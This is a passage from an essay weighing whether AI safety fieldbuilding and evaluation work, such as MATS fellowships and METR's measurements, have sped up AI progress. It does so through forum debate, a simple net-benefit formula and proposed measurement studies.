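In 2026 LessWrong users argued about whether this history is a guide to the future. One of them thought later events had supported Barnes's comment, but expected new recruits to speed up AI much less now that belief in AGI is common at the labs. If 8,000 of the 10,000 researchers in the earlier example now take AGI seriously, and 400 of those came from the safety community, the community's share of researchers who take AGI seriously has fallen from 25 per cent to 5 per cent.

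Another participant answered that OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for a huge proportion of the last decade's progress, and that safety researchers were closely involved in both. The participant argued that an estimate of the safety community's share of capabilities work will therefore be badly wrong if it leaves out helping to create the labs, and that the share is very significant once the labs are included.

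These positions are compatible, since one is about the past and the other is mostly about the effect of recruiting more people now. The abundance of investment supports the more optimistic view of the future. A founder who wants to build AGI no longer needs an introduction at the Singularity Summit, because investors everywhere are looking for such people. But that abundance also makes it easier for safety researchers to sell useful skills, as Mechanize and Calaveras show.

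Safety research could also supply the labs with another method they badly need. Ngo names two candidates. Some researchers are looking for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and a lab could use the same methods to grade those tasks and train on them. Others, particularly at Anthropic, are trying to automate alignment research, which requires much the same abilities as automating capabilities research. If either attempt succeeds, a fairly small number of safety researchers could still speed up AI a lot.

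The average new recruit to AI safety probably speeds up AI far less than one did in 2015. But many people think the harm hasn't shrunk in proportion, because losing a month matters more now that AI is close to doing its own research than it did when models could barely write a paragraph.

### Whether evaluators speed up AI too

The participant who stressed the labs' part in the last decade's progress also applied Barnes's argument to her own organisation, METR, saying that she underestimates how much it contributes to acceleration. The worry is about what other people do with METR's measurements, since METR doesn't sell training tasks or build models. At least one person who has built tasks for METR shares this worry.

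People could understand METR's work correctly and still use it to speed up AI. An investor might extend METR's graph of task lengths into the future and put another billion dollars into a lab. An AI company might copy the kind of task METR uses and train its models on it.

If the graph raised spending on frontier research by 0.1 per cent, and progress is proportional to spending, it would speed up AI by about nine hours a year. A 1 per cent rise would speed it up by nearly four days a year, similar to a generous estimate for a large seller of RL environments. Nobody has measured the effect, but the smaller number seems more likely because investors already had revenue figures, other benchmarks and the models themselves to impress them.

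Measurement also has uses that an ordinary training task doesn't. Labs can hardly agree to slow down at some level of capability if they can't tell when a model has reached it, and regulators need to know what they are regulating. METR's assessment of how far AI had sped up research inside Anthropic gave outsiders information that only the company would otherwise have had. Evaluators probably do speed up AI, but given these uses, that is a poor reason to stop evaluating. They would do better to consider which results to publish in a form that an investor can copy into a presentation.

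### A small model of the net effect

Suppose fieldbuilding lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by *B* percentage points through the research, laws and warnings that come out of it. Suppose it also brings AI forward by *M* months, and that each month of delay would have lowered the risk by *v* points. Then:

net benefit = *B* − *M* × *v*

Fieldbuilding does more good than harm if *v* is below *B* ÷ *M*. The formula treats every month as equally valuable, which is only roughly true for short periods.

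All three numbers are uncertain. There is one survey figure for the benefits, from about 2021, cited in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What do you think are the biggest mistakes that the AI Safety community is currently making?* The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 50 years at 5 per cent. The median was 25 per cent when respondents were asked to imagine that people linked to longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did no further work on AI safety and governance.

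Subtracting the two estimates gives 20 points for the community's future work, but much of that gap may come from a longer period, since the 25 per cent doesn't seem to have had the same 50-year limit. Respondents also had to assume that nothing else important changed, so the figure leaves out any effect on the speed of AI. It is at best an estimate of *B*, based on guesses about a hypothetical world, and the true value could easily be a few points or close to zero.

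The value of delay comes from the earlier example, in which two extra years cut the risk from 15 to 10 per cent, or about 0.2 percentage points a month. The table assumes that the whole safety movement has lowered the risk by 3 points.

| AI brought forward by | A month is worth 0.02 points | A month is worth 0.1 points | A month is worth 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +2.9 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
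| 2 years | +2.5 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| 5 years | +1.8 | −3.0 | −9.0 |

Two people who agree that the movement brought AI forward by two years and lowered the risk by 3 points can therefore still disagree about whether it helped. It helped on balance only if each month of acceleration is equivalent to less than 0.125 points of added risk, and they may disagree about that rate.

Someone who thinks like the founders of Mechanize would also count the lives lost to delay, which on the earlier figures are equivalent to about 0.03 points of risk a month. Anyone who counts only people alive now, and thinks a month's delay cuts the risk by 0.02 points, should regard acceleration as a small benefit and so see little harm in fieldbuilding speeding up AI.

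The value of a month also depends on when it comes. Amodei wants extra time with models that are already very capable. Acceleration in the 2010s mostly moved the whole schedule earlier, so people may have had just as many months with nearly dangerous models, but at a time when the field was smaller and governments knew less. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a future in which AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2045. In that future, the safety community would have 20 more years to understand the problem and build up resources, but might struggle to find good ways to spend its money. This suggests valuing the months lost to early fieldbuilding less than the months gained from a slowdown now.

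The same formula works for a single year of fellowships, which is closer to what Coefficient Giving has to decide. The assumptions are again invented, apart from the eight-to-one ratio:

- The programme brings in 100 people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Eighty do safety work, ten do capabilities work and ten do something else.
- There are already 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers.
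- Ten more capabilities researchers speed up AI by about five hours over a year, according to the simple model of research labour that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic.
- A year of all safety research lowers the risk by half a point. Eight per cent more researchers get about 4 per cent more done, which is worth 0.02 points.

On these figures, the programme does net harm only if a month's delay is worth nearly 3 points, which hardly anyone believes. But if one of the 100 founds a company like Mechanize and it brings AI forward by five days, the top of the main range for Mechanize, the break-even value falls to about 0.12 points a month. Someone who values a month's delay at 0.05 points would still fund the programme, but someone who values it at 0.2 points would not.

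A funder doesn't know in advance which fellows will found companies that speed up AI, so the chance that a fellow will do so is a better guide. If fellows start such companies at the rate seen at MATS, roughly one in 446, the expected speed-up is a little over one day for every 100 people, and the break-even value is nearly half a point a month. That is comfortably above most of the values considered here, even though the estimate assumes that Calaveras, which is tiny, speeds up AI as much as Mechanize does.

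The remaining risk is that one of the 100 starts a frontier lab that brings AI forward by a year. A 1 per cent chance of this adds almost four days to the expected speed-up, more than everything else combined, and would push the break-even value back down to about 0.12 points. One per cent is probably too high now that a frontier lab costs billions of dollars, since it would mean MATS's fellows together had more than a 4 per cent chance of starting another Anthropic. But a few hundred careers are too few to rule it out.

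The programme's benefit is just as uncertain. One LessWrong commenter worried that much of today's safety research makes current models behave well but doesn't help people learn to control a system far smarter than they are. If so, the 80 safety researchers might mostly be helping the labs sell their products, and the programme would do more harm than good even if delaying AI were only slightly valuable.

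### What researchers could measure

Fellowships could learn much more about their own effect. The best simple study would compare applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. In a programme as selective as MATS, these two groups are probably very similar, so a large difference in their later careers would mostly be due to the programme. Researchers could look everybody up online after three and five years, as BlueDot did for its alignment course, and record who works on safety, who works on capabilities and who has started a company. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison even better.

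Such a study could easily detect a large effect on a common outcome, but not an effect on a rare one. If 80 per cent of those accepted and 50 per cent of those rejected ended up in safety, the difference would be obvious with 100 people in each group. If the programme doubled the share who went into capabilities, from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, which might take several programmes several years. If it doubled the share who started a capabilities company, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, they would need more than 20,000 in each group. The study would almost certainly miss that effect, even though starting a capabilities company could do more damage than the other outcomes.

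The comparison would also measure only the effect of being accepted to one programme. Rejected applicants may join a similar fellowship instead, and the comparison would then show little effect even if fellowships as a whole had a large one.

Coefficient Giving could also repeat its 2023 survey with the people it left out, asking several hundred pretraining researchers and founders of RL companies for their top four influences without mentioning safety. If 1 per cent named a university safety group, 80,000 Hours or Yudkowsky, the pipeline into capabilities would look small, but 15 per cent would be a serious problem for Bergal's team. The funder should hire somebody else to run the survey, since respondents might guess its purpose if they knew who was asking.

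Researchers would have to decide in advance whom to count. In a discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, participants disagreed about how many people in the safety community worked on capabilities, and one suggested this was partly because they defined the community differently. Some counted Anthropic's capabilities researchers and everyone who had used a safety grant to start a doctorate, while others left most of them out. The choice can easily change the answer by a factor of three. For example, 30 capabilities researchers would be 3 per cent of a community of 1,000 but 10 per cent of a community of 300.

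The effect of evaluations on investment is harder to study. Researchers could ask lab managers and investors which measurements they had used in budget decisions, and check whether companies began training on a skill soon after somebody published a test of it. The answers would be rough, because a new test often appears when interest in the skill is already high.

Researchers cannot rerun the 2010s without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or find out how a world without Yudkowsky would have reacted to ChatGPT. They also cannot directly observe the value of a month's delay, because the world will go through the transition to advanced AI only once. Forecasters can give estimates and explain them, which would at least show whether two people disagree about the past or only about how much a delay is worth.

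It is also hard to detect when researchers hold back ideas that would speed up AI. A commenter on Ngo's essay recalled a research retreat in early 2023 where participants noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write out their reasoning as they worked. The participants decided not to publish the ideas and went back to theory. According to the commenter, they got practically no credit for this, and their group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If fieldbuilding has taught many people to behave like this, it has slowed AI in ways that a survey of jobs and companies would miss.
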